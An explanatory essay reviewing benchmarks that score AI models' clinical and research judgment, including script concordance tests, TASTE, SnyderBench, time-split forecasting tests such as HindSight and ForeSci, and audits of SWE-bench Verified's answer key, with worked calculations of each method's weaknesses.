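In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models script concordance tests. The 750 questions came from ten sets in different countries and specialties. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, nine of the ten sets had never been released, which reduces the risk that the questions were in the models' training data. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully trained) physicians.

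PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8 percent. The older GPT-4o came second, at 63.9 percent. Most of the other models designed to reason at length before answering scored lower, including o1-preview (58.2), DeepSeek R1 (55.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1). The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. All of them scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical examinations.

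Part of that last difference comes from the scoring. A good doctor can score close to 100 percent on a multiple-choice test, while the experts in the 9, 4 and 2 example average about 75 percent. The comparison with attending physicians is more informative because they were scored the same way.

The reasoning models also chose −2 and +2 too often. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and they may well be right. But the earlier criticisms suggest that the models also lost credit for how they used the scale, as when a model gets the direction right but picks −2 where the panel prefers −1. In the tests that Lubarsky and colleagues studied, the panels chose an extreme answer only 18 to 32 percent of the time. Rescoring the models' answers on a three-point scale would show how much of their shortfall came from their use of the scale.

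Crediting more than one right answer would not excuse the models' worst fault. McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway (*Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*) that about 30 percent of the questions contained irrelevant information, and that the models treated it as significant about 90 percent of the time. On those questions they answered "more likely" or "less likely" when the right answer was "no change", which is an error on any scale. This affects 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent of the test. If those answers earned an average credit of 0.4, a model would lose about 16 points.

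Because of those questions, the imaginary examinee who always answers 0 also gets full marks on nearly a third of the test, plus partial credit on much of the rest, and might score close to the weaker models. Evaluators who use this scoring should publish the score for always answering 0 next to the models' scores, so readers can see how much of a result requires any judgment.

These models are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since included the 750 questions in a collection of 30 medical tests run on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It ranks the models by how often each beats the others across the tests. This avoids defining a good percentage on a script concordance test, but it cannot show whether the best model has caught up with attending physicians. *ER-Reason* (2025), a set of tests based on emergency-room cases, also draws on script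 concordance to check whether a model revises its beliefs as a physician would.

Researchers have also tried using language models to write and score the tests. Finding 15 experts is expensive, and *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (Hudon, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether simulated experts could replace them. Charlin, who developed the original format, co-wrote the paper. Simulated experts could save a great deal of work in teaching, but using their answers as the key for evaluating models would be circular, because 15 answers from one model are closer to one opinion repeated than to 15 opinions. Any model with similar tendencies would score well.

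Some recent medical studies have replaced votes with scoring that credits every answer experts consider reasonable. For each case in the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a group of five that included two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field developed a scoring guide over several rounds of revision. The researchers warn that a score of 40 percent on such a guide is neither a pass nor a fail, because nobody is expected to mention everything on it.

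This approach is fairer to unusual answers, but a scoring guide with no penalty for unnecessary steps has the same fault as the patient management problems. As in the August 2026 test on safety papers, a longer list can then raise the score but never lower it, and a language model can easily write one. An evaluator could deduct points for each suggestion in proportion to what the test or experiment would cost to run.

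## TASTE and SnyderBench: expert preference as the answer key

Vote-share scoring keeps the questions on which experts disagree. TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, instead builds its answer key only from cases where an expert has a clear preference. A model reads two proposals for AI safety projects and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. TASTE doesn't replay a past project, so there is no outcome to bias the judges, and the answer key consists entirely of expert opinion.

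### From ratings to an answer key

Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship, and inferred questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions, each with three of the model's proposals.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them independently read each set of three and scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), marking their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each rater revised their own scores.

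A comparison entered the benchmark if one rater was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference became the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 comparisons, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues estimated human performance using scores from the raters in the other discussion pair, who had not heard the conversation. Because most comparisons involve proposals from different questions, often with different raters, they drew one outside rater's score at random for each proposal. The proposal in the answer key had the higher score 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single outside rater had scored both proposals, agreement with the key was 83 percent.

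### What 60 percent means

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60 percent (about 55 of the 92 pairs), compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Kimi K3 scored 59 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 58 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 percent.

The standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 5 percentage points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70. Its position between chance and the human figure is

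(60 − 50)/(77 − 50) = 37 percent.

A model could score higher on TASTE than the human figure of 77 percent. Suppose each pair has a consensus answer, and each rater independently matches it with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both match it or both miss it, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives *p* = 0.87. A model that always found the consensus would then score 87 percent. On the same assumptions, Fable 5 matches the consensus about 64 percent of the time, which is still 37 percent of the way from chance to the human rate. Random errors in the key therefore do not explain the gap between Fable 5 and the human raters.

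However, luck could explain much of Fable 5's lead over other models. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60 percent on average. The actual scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which guessing would also produce. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 percent and the much more capable Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model has better judgment. The best evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing is that its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as its reasoning effort increased.

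The human figure is also uncertain. When Baig and colleagues randomly chose which pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit, human agreement ranged from 70 to 82 percent. Excluding every pair that contains one of the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs. On those, humans scored about 70 percent and Fable 5 scored 62 percent. That puts Fable 5's score 60 percent of the way from chance to the human figure, rather than 37 percent.

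The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 separate judgments would. Two scores can differ by two points only if at least one of them is 1, 4 or 5. Only 14 of the benchmark's 50 proposals have such a score, so every pair includes at least one of those 14. One rater also supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the test partly measures how well one can predict that person's taste.

Some of the models' errors came from judging how well a proposal answered its question, which both the raters and the models had been told to ignore. Fable 5 chose correctly 31 percent of the time when both proposals answered the same question and 69 percent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but Fable 5's score on them was well below chance, which suggests a consistent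 mistake.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In the main test, the model had to predict the scores of a particular rater it knew almost nothing about. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46 percent.

### Keeping the clear preferences

Requiring a clear preference makes the answer key more reliable. Among raters who were strongly confident after discussion, agreement on proposals from different questions was 64 percent when the scores differed by at least one point and 79 percent when they differed by at least two. These figures imply that agreement was only about 61 percent when the scores differed by exactly one point.

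But the two-point rule also excludes many of the decisions that a research manager has to make. About 72 percent of all the scores were 2 or 3, yet TASTE has no pairs that compare a 2 with a 3. It also has none that compare a 4 with a 5, which is the choice a fellowship with too many good applications has to make. In the training example, engineers would probably agree that checking the data is better than restarting the run unchanged, but might disagree about whether to check the data or the machines first. A benchmark made only of clear preferences would keep the first comparison and drop the second. A model could then score well by recognising bad ideas, even if it couldn't help choose between good ones.

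Some disagreement should be removed because it comes from mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. In 17 percent, one rater had misread the proposal. In another 6 percent, both raters found the text confusing, and in 9 percent, one rater didn't know about relevant earlier work. Together, these causes account for about a third of the disagreements.

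A larger share, 44 percent, involved real differences in judgment. About half of these were over facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and the rest were over how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. An evaluator could eventually settle many of the factual disputes by running the experiments. The pairs in those disputes might test judgment better than pairs everyone finds easy, but the answer key would take longer to produce.

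Models seem to weigh the criteria differently from the raters. Five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Their own preferences correlated closely with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83) but had little consistent relation to novelty. The raters' preferences correlated only 0.07 to 0.23 with importance and 0.36 to 0.51 with novelty. The models may be bad at recognising important work, or they may be losing points over priorities that the raters themselves dispute.

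A different panel could have other priorities. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the result may not apply to AI safety. If it does, an answer key based on expert preference will undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

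### Whether discussion helped

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also spread a persuasive colleague's mistake. Comparing each rater with the two people in the other pair is a sensible check, because an error that spreads within one pair should not increase agreement with the other. The table shows this agreement for proposals that answered the same question.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
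|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only for ratings people were strongly confident in, and that 9-point rise is about one standard error, so it could be chance. The rise that Baig and colleagues emphasise, from 53 percent for all ratings before discussion to 68 percent for confident ones afterwards, is firmer, but it combines the effects of discussion and confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 percent agreement, so discussion may add something that averaging does not.

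This check cannot detect errors that both pairs share. All ten raters came from two AI safety organisations and may have read the same papers and followed the same research fashions. They also rated the proposals between March and June 2026, with instructions to judge them as if it were February 1. The experiments on hindsight bias found that people cannot reliably set aside what they have learned since.

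### Ten minutes per proposal

Commenters on the study raised two objections about fairness. One commenter pointed out that the humans could discuss their judgments while the models could not, and that human agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion. With the same confidence and score-gap filters applied to the scores from before the discussion, the humans agreed 59 percent of the time on proposals from different questions. That is close to Fable 5's 60 percent, though the pairs were different.

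One of the researchers behind TASTE replied that a capable reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time more efficiently than by imitating a two-person discussion. The researcher accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models perform worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

The other objection was that neither side had enough time or information. Raters had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web, so it could not check whether someone had already done the proposed work. With more time and information, both scores might rise, and the gap between them could grow or shrink.

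In an earlier round without discussion, Baig and colleagues found that raters preferred model-written proposals to human ones about half the time. The raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result was probably noise rather than evidence of equal quality. In December 2025 the team entered two model-written proposals in the real selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team thinks the better model-written proposals seemed equal to human ones partly because reviewers had too little time.

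Even with more time, the answer key would still measure agreement, because nobody carried out any of the proposals. The preferred project in a pair might have found nothing while the rejected one produced an important result, and research ideas can change rank once people carry them out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on experiments that a coding agent ran, and the best model exceeded the expert baseline. TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, so it does not test whether a model can choose one.

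### Study designs and questions in political science

SnyderBench, from November 2026, scores the choice of question separately from the design of the study. Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models propose studies of cause and effect in American politics in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* Fifteen attempts per model produced over 260 usable proposals in total. The human standard was Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's adviser and frequent co-author.

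AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics compared each model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing who had written which. They chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important, assuming that nobody already knew the answer. Hall and Myers picked human graders who didn't know much about Snyder's work. The blinding is less secure for the AI graders, which may have been trained on his papers.

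GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Almost all new models from January 2026 onward won more than half of the design comparisons. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports a 93 percent win rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the choice of question, no OpenAI model reached a 50 percent win rate, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

The models had seen some of Snyder's work, because Hall and Myers gave them summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. This matters less than it would if the models had to recover hidden experiments, since their task was to propose something else. But the graders had to assume that the answers were unknown, so a model could earn credit for a variation on someone else's famous study.

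The design comparison probably favours the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the models were trained on text about methods that came later. Snyder also had to work with data he could get, whereas a model can propose an elegant natural experiment, in which some event divides people almost at random, without checking that the records exist or that the division was close to random.

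The comparison of questions probably favours Snyder because it uses his highly cited papers, which tend to be those whose questions other researchers found important. This selects his questions by outcome and leaves out the ones he considered and dropped, which would be easier to beat.

Hall and Myers suggest two reasons for the weaker results on questions. Models may not yet have learned what makes political research important, or question quality may be too vague for anyone to aim at. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, which supports the second explanation.

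Low agreement between graders does not rule out a real difference, though. Suppose two graders each independently prefer Snyder's question in 65 percent of pairs. They would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5 percent of pairs, barely more than chance, even though both favour Snyder overall. An evaluator could therefore learn that a model's questions are worse on average without being able to tell reliably which question is better in any single pair. Hall and Myers would also like to test the models against Snyder's unpublished ideas, which the models could not recognise and which could not have been chosen for their citation counts.

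## Scoring predictions against the later literature

TASTE and SnyderBench score proposals by opinion, because nobody carried the proposals out. In a time-split test, the evaluator chooses a date, gives the system only material from before it, asks for a prediction or an idea, and compares the reply with papers published afterwards. For example, an evaluator could give a model everything published about unstable training runs up to June 2024 and ask whether a lower learning rate or stricter data filtering prevents more crashes. A 2025 paper reporting experiments with both would supply the answer.

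The answer key in this example is the result of an experiment. Other time-split tests use the field's behaviour, such as which topics researchers took up or which papers they cited. Experimental results are better evidence of whether an idea was good, but both kinds of key contain only what somebody chose to try and then to publish.

### Predicting which idea worked better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two published ideas to a model, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Both outcomes are known because researchers had run both ideas on the same benchmarks. The record of a single project, by contrast, shows only what followed from the option the researchers chose.

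Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same conference paper, because differences in setup can distort comparisons between papers. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's stated training cutoff of June 1, 2024.

Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs, with a tool that found and summarised relevant older papers. It chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning. Each model answered twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got no credit if its two answers differed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25 percent, while one that picked an idea at random and chose it both times would score 50 percent.

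Wen and colleagues compared their system with 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, on 45 pairs. Each group's majority vote was right on 22 pairs in total (48.9 percent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). If the system's successes were unrelated to the researchers', its seven-pair lead would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Taking the best expert on each topic gives 60 percent, but choosing the best of five people after seeing their scores would raise even random guessers' accuracy above 50 percent.

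The experts also agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by chance. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, roughly as long as the TASTE raters spent on each proposal. If experts working at that speed can hardly tell which idea will succeed, their preferences are a poor substitute for results.

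### Looking for shortcuts

A model could do well on such pairs without understanding the ideas, for instance by always choosing the newer one. Wen and colleagues checked for this by splitting the test pairs according to whether the newer idea had won, and accuracy hardly differed between the two groups. The system slightly favored ideas with longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on its choices.

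They then had a language model suggest other features the system might be using, such as more advanced mathematics, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3 percent of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent when it pointed to the loser. The system's accuracy is therefore partly correlated with surface features, but most of it remains when those features mislead. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out shortcuts they did not think of.

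The most demanding check used unpublished ideas from an earlier study. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system judged 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, and was right on 21 of them, or 63.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 47 to 80. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the existing method won, so we can't tell whether the system did better than it would have by always picking the existing method.

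### A larger set with a weaker time split

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs from PapersWithCode, a website that kept leaderboards for AI benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which then scored 77.1 percent on 869 test pairs. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 61.1 percent.

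In the main test, Mule and colleagues divided ideas from the same period of each leaderboard between training and testing, rather than splitting them by date. The model could learn which kinds of method were winning in 2022 and apply that to other methods from 2022, whereas a forecaster in 2022 would not have had those results.

They also built a set of 705 later pairs, from papers published in 2024 or after and from fields other than language processing.

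| Test | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 later pairs | 77% | About 52% (GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning) |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs judged by experts | 64% | 49% (majority of five experts) |
| Wen and colleagues, 33 unpublished pairs | 64% | None |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs from the same period | 77% | 61% (GPT-5) |
| Mule and colleagues, 705 later pairs from other fields | 46% (best version 49%) | 46% (GPT-5) |

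Mule and colleagues also count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders, so a score of 46 percent is not necessarily worse than chance. On the main test, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85 percent of the time. If the model that scored 46 percent was 85 percent consistent on the later pairs too, it was right on about 54 percent of the pairs where its answer stayed the same. The later pairs differ from the training pairs in both date and field, so either could explain the drop.

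Their best model scored 67.5 percent on the pairs that Wen and colleagues built. This is encouraging, but Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its original training data may have included information about some of those papers.

Some of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model's explanations often included the claim that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Favouring newer ideas is sensible when predicting a leaderboard, because newer methods usually win, but it is a poor way to decide what to try next.

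### Failures that nobody published

Suppose laboratories try 100 new methods and 20 of them beat the existing one. Researchers publish 16 of the 20 successes but only 4 of the 80 failures. A model that always predicts that the new method will win would be right about 80 percent of the published comparisons but only 20 percent of all the experiments.

The missing failures also affect how useful the predictions from Wen and colleagues' system are, although it does not follow such a simple rule. Suppose it recognises 77 percent of both successes and failures. Among published methods, it would approve 12.3 successes and 0.9 failures, so 93 percent of the methods it approved would work. Among everything the laboratories tried, it would approve 15.4 successes and 18.4 failures, so only 46 percent would work. At the 64 percent accuracy it reached on unpublished ideas, that share would fall to 30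 percent.

Even 30 percent would beat the 20 percent success rate of trying methods at random, so a laboratory could still save a good deal of computing time by running the approved methods first. But a reader who takes 77 percent as the chance that an approved method will work would be far too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that unpublished failures are as hard to recognise as published ones, which nobody has tested.

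A published idea also differs from the original idea, because its inventors have usually dropped the parts that did not work and settled on the details that did. Wen and colleagues removed the results from their descriptions but took the descriptions from finished papers, so the model judged the polished version of each idea, whereas the researcher who suspects her learning rate has only a rough plan.

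### Matching new ideas to later papers

When a model proposes its own idea, the evaluator can search the later literature for something similar. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared two systems, both built on Llama-3.3-70B, that each produced 100 ideas. One system started each idea from an existing paper and searched for related work from before June 2023. The other received only the name of a topic, such as diffusion models or hallucination.

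Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. A program turned every idea and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted a paper as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96 out of 1. Each matching paper *p* then received an impact score,

h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p),

where c(p) is its citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most cited gets 1. The other term, v(p), is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score was the highest score among its matches, or zero if it had none.

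The system that searched the literature averaged 0.297 and the other 0.119, a 2.5-fold difference. A judge model rated the two sets of ideas almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10 (p = 0.584, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time). Jiang concludes that judge models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. Among the ideas from the literature-searching system, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against later papers (a rank correlation of −0.29).

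Most of the 2.5-fold difference comes from how often ideas matched anything. A match was found for 81 percent of the literature-searching system's ideas and 42 percent of the other system's, a ratio of 1.9. The average scores among matched ideas were 0.297/0.81 = 0.37 and 0.119/0.42 = 0.28, a ratio of 1.3.

Citations seem to have contributed little to the scores. The literature-searching system's median score was 0.403, almost exactly the 0.4 a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference. A paper that didn't appear at one would need two thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the pool to reach 0.403. The score for a typical idea therefore mainly reflects whether at least one similar paper got into a leading conference. This is more likely in a crowded area, where an idea has more matches and only the best one counts.

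The difference also depends on the similarity threshold. The literature-searching system was ahead at every threshold tested, but its lead grew from 1.1-fold at 0.93 to 3.8-fold at 0.965. Starting from an existing paper probably made its ideas more specific and closer to what people were already working on, which may be a real advantage but is not the same as having better ideas.

In Jiang's test, the period to be predicted also overlaps by six months with Llama-3.3's training data, which runs to December 2023. Jiang calls those six months a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the test period starts. Both systems used the same model, so the overlap does not obviously explain the difference between them.

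### Vague predictions

A matching test can reward vagueness. "New methods will make large training runs more stable" would match dozens of papers, while "a checksum on every data file will catch corruption before it stops a run" might match none. Suppose 313 papers appear on a topic. If each has a 1 percent chance of matching a broad idea, the chance that at least one matches is 96 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of matching a specific idea, the chance that at least one matches is 27 percent.

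In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on one of 52 machine learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over roughly the next four months. They used 12 starting dates per topic, for a total of 624 tests, with an average of 313 later papers per test. A judge model decided whether each idea matched a later paper closely enough in problem, method and details.

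Working from a summary of the recent papers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, made at least one successful forecast in 94.9 percent of the tests. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, did so in 75.6 percent when given the same kind of summary. Li, Tang and colleagues had 832 of the forecasts rated for breadth, without regard to whether they had come true, and the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were broader. A stricter matching rule did not remove these models' advantage in every case, so breadth may not fully explain it. Still, ranking the models by success rate alone would have rewarded vagueness as well as foresight.

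### Good evidence for the wrong conclusion

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) limits vagueness by asking the model for a definite decision. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI and are split evenly among four kinds. The model has to say which direction will gain momentum, identify the main bottleneck in an area, rank research options for a team, or choose a suitable conference for a project. The model may use only a library of papers published before the cutoff. Many tasks have several good answers. Direction questions, for instance, have an average of 4.4 acceptable alternatives to the main answer.

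ForeSci gives separate scores for whether an answer agrees with later developments, whether its factual claims were right, whether the earlier papers support it, and how persuasive a reviewer would find it. These scores often differ. In one task, a system had to rank five research directions for AI models that simulate the visual world. It ranked better evaluation methods last because the existing ones were immature. The answer key ranked them first for much the same reason, since the field had promising models but no good way to show that they helped. The system's answer scored 0.89 out of 1 for support from the earlier papers and 0.20 for agreement with the key.

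On questions about bottlenecks, an agent called ARIS made the most accurate claims with three of the four underlying models, but with all four, its answers had the weakest support from the evidence. A correct prediction therefore does not prove that the model reasoned well from what it read, and an answer with good citations may still be wrong.

Persuasiveness was almost unrelated to being right, with a rank correlation of 0.09 between persuasiveness and agreement with later developments over 10,000 answers. Agents that searched the library before answering scored on average 0.05 higher on persuasiveness than models answering directly, but only 0.02 higher on agreement. A judge who rewards persuasive answers would overestimate the improvement.

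The answer key also involves interpretation. A language model drafted the questions and answers from the papers, and human experts revised and approved them. It is reasonable to think the field was moving toward putting evaluation first, but also reasonable to think a small team should wait for better tools. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that ranking research options and choosing conferences depend on preferences, and they recommend using the benchmark to study how systems fail rather than to name the best one.

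### Citations and awards

Counting citations avoids the problem of interpretation. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30,000 questions about citations, conference awards, researchers' future topics and benchmark scores. One type of question asks which of four papers from the same conference and year will have the most citations. Because the papers are the same age, none has had longer to collect citations.

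The model also sees the authors' names and the citation counts of earlier papers, so it could look up how well each team's previous work had done and choose the most famous team. This would probably predict well without requiring the model to judge the idea. Letting models explore the earlier data with software tools raised their accuracy on citations by about 10 percentage points. We would expect this gain if the authors' records contain useful clues, but other patterns in the data could also explain it.

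Ye and colleagues counted citations in November 2025 for papers from two conferences that year, so the papers had little time to be cited. Early citations favour work that others can use immediately and topics that are already popular. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that visibility affects citations and that important work may gain recognition slowly. Committees decide awards, so predicting them is closer to predicting expert opinion than to predicting whether an idea was right.

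Another team tried to remove the advantage of fame by showing models only a summary of each paper's central idea. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models compared the ideas in pairs, and all predicted the ranking about equally badly, even when told that only citations mattered. If predicting this ranking were a good test of research judgment, the stronger models should have done somewhat better. The team had also excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, which removed the little-cited papers that would have been easiest to identify.

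The most important papers may be the least predictable. In Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a set of forecasting tasks based on about 100,000 AI papers, the most highly cited papers were consistently the hardest to predict.

### How imitation can beat better ideas

Suppose two models each propose five ways to prevent training crashes. Model F suggests variations on a learning-rate method that a famous laboratory has just published. Model G suggests ways to detect corrupted data, which few researchers find exciting. Over the next 30 months, published papers match four of F's ideas and one of G's. If someone had carried out every idea, each of F's would have saved a typical project one day, and each of G's four days.

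| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that match a later paper | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Score | 80% | 20% |
| Days saved if someone carried out all five | 5 | 20 |

F scores four times as high as G, although its ideas are a quarter as useful. The evaluator can't see the last row, because nobody carried out four of G's ideas. Weighting the matches by citations would probably widen the gap, since papers that build on a famous method tend to attract attention.

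A predicted idea may be missing from the later literature because researchers ignored it, tried it without success and published nothing, or have not got to it yet. Only a failed attempt counts against the idea. Jiang concedes that a score of zero does not make an idea bad and that the method may undervalue revolutionary work, but accepts these limits in order to measure whether a system anticipates real trends.

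The score carries some information about quality if researchers tend to pursue better ideas. Suppose they take up 60 percent of good ideas and 30 percent of poor ones. A model whose ideas are 80 percent good would then score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 percent, and one whose ideas are 40 percent good would score 42 percent. The better model scores higher, but a 40-point difference in quality produces only a 12-point difference in score. If the weaker model chose more fashionable topics and each of its ideas became 15 points more likely to be taken up as a result, it would score 57 percent, which is higher than the better model's score.

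Scoring ideas one at a time also misses what happens when many people follow the same model. Ai2 simulated a year of AI research by having a language model write new papers month by month and adding them to the literature it worked from. Each paper differed from earlier real work about as much as a real paper would, but the simulated papers grew increasingly similar to each other. Checking each idea for a match in the later literature would not detect this, because every idea could have a match even if the whole collection covered a much narrower range of ideas than human research did.

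### The case for using outcomes

Designers of these tests know that their answer keys are imperfect. Ye and colleagues call citations and awards "imperfect proxies for idea quality", but point out that anyone can check them. A program can also produce thousands of questions from public records, with no need to pay experts, and can replace old questions as new papers appear, before models learn the answers.

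The main advantage is that an outcome does not depend on what a judge finds impressive. In Jiang's test, the judge model rated the ideas written without any reading as more novel and more likely to have an impact. Training a system to please that judge might produce grand proposals with little substance. Citation counts are also flawed, but their flaws have different causes, so agreement between citations and a judge is stronger evidence than agreement between two judge models.

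The independence is only partial where a judge model decides what counts as a match or experts interpret the later literature. It is most complete in the work of Wen and colleagues, where researchers had already run both ideas and reported the results in a paper. Even there, those researchers chose the benchmarks and may have put more effort into tuning their own method than its rival.

Jiang recommends reporting both kinds of score. When they conflict, neither score shows which is right. The judge gave above-average ratings to 60 of the 200 ideas that scored zero against later papers, and the only way to find out whether those ideas were empty or just unfashionable is to carry some of them out.

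## SWE-bench Verified: a key that was partly wrong and partly leaked

Carrying out a research idea can take months, but a programmer can try a proposed bug fix in minutes. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses bugs that people have already fixed and scores a model by running its fix, without a judge. It is weak evidence of how well a model can choose a research direction, because the bug report sets the problem. But engineers have examined its answer key unusually closely and found many errors, even though anyone could check the answers by running them.

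### How a past fix becomes a test

Each task starts from a bug report for one of 12 open-source projects written in Python and hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark's creators kept only fixes that a project's maintainers had accepted and that came with new or changed tests. Tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

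The model receives the bug report and the code from before the human's fix, but not the tests. Its answer has to pass the tests that failed before that fix and passed afterwards. It also has to pass tests that passed both before and after, which check that the change has not broken something else.

A model can therefore pass with code very different from the human's. But the person who wrote the tests was checking one particular fix. In the training example, the researcher might add a function called *check_files* and write a test that gives it a damaged file. A model that puts the same check inside the existing loading program has also solved the problem, but it fails because the test calls a function that its version does not have.

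### Screening by hand

Faults like this were common in the original benchmark. One bug report described a library ignoring a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the program to show a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. After removing 68.3 percent for these and other faults, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

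GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. The screening removed some hard tasks along with the unfair ones, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible. Not all of them were, because GPT-4o must have passed about 8 percent of the tasks that the developers rejected to score 16 percent overall.

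### What the second audit found

Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10 percent of the Verified tasks were still faulty. The following February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in 82 (59.4 percent) of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers had reviewed each of these tasks.

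| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
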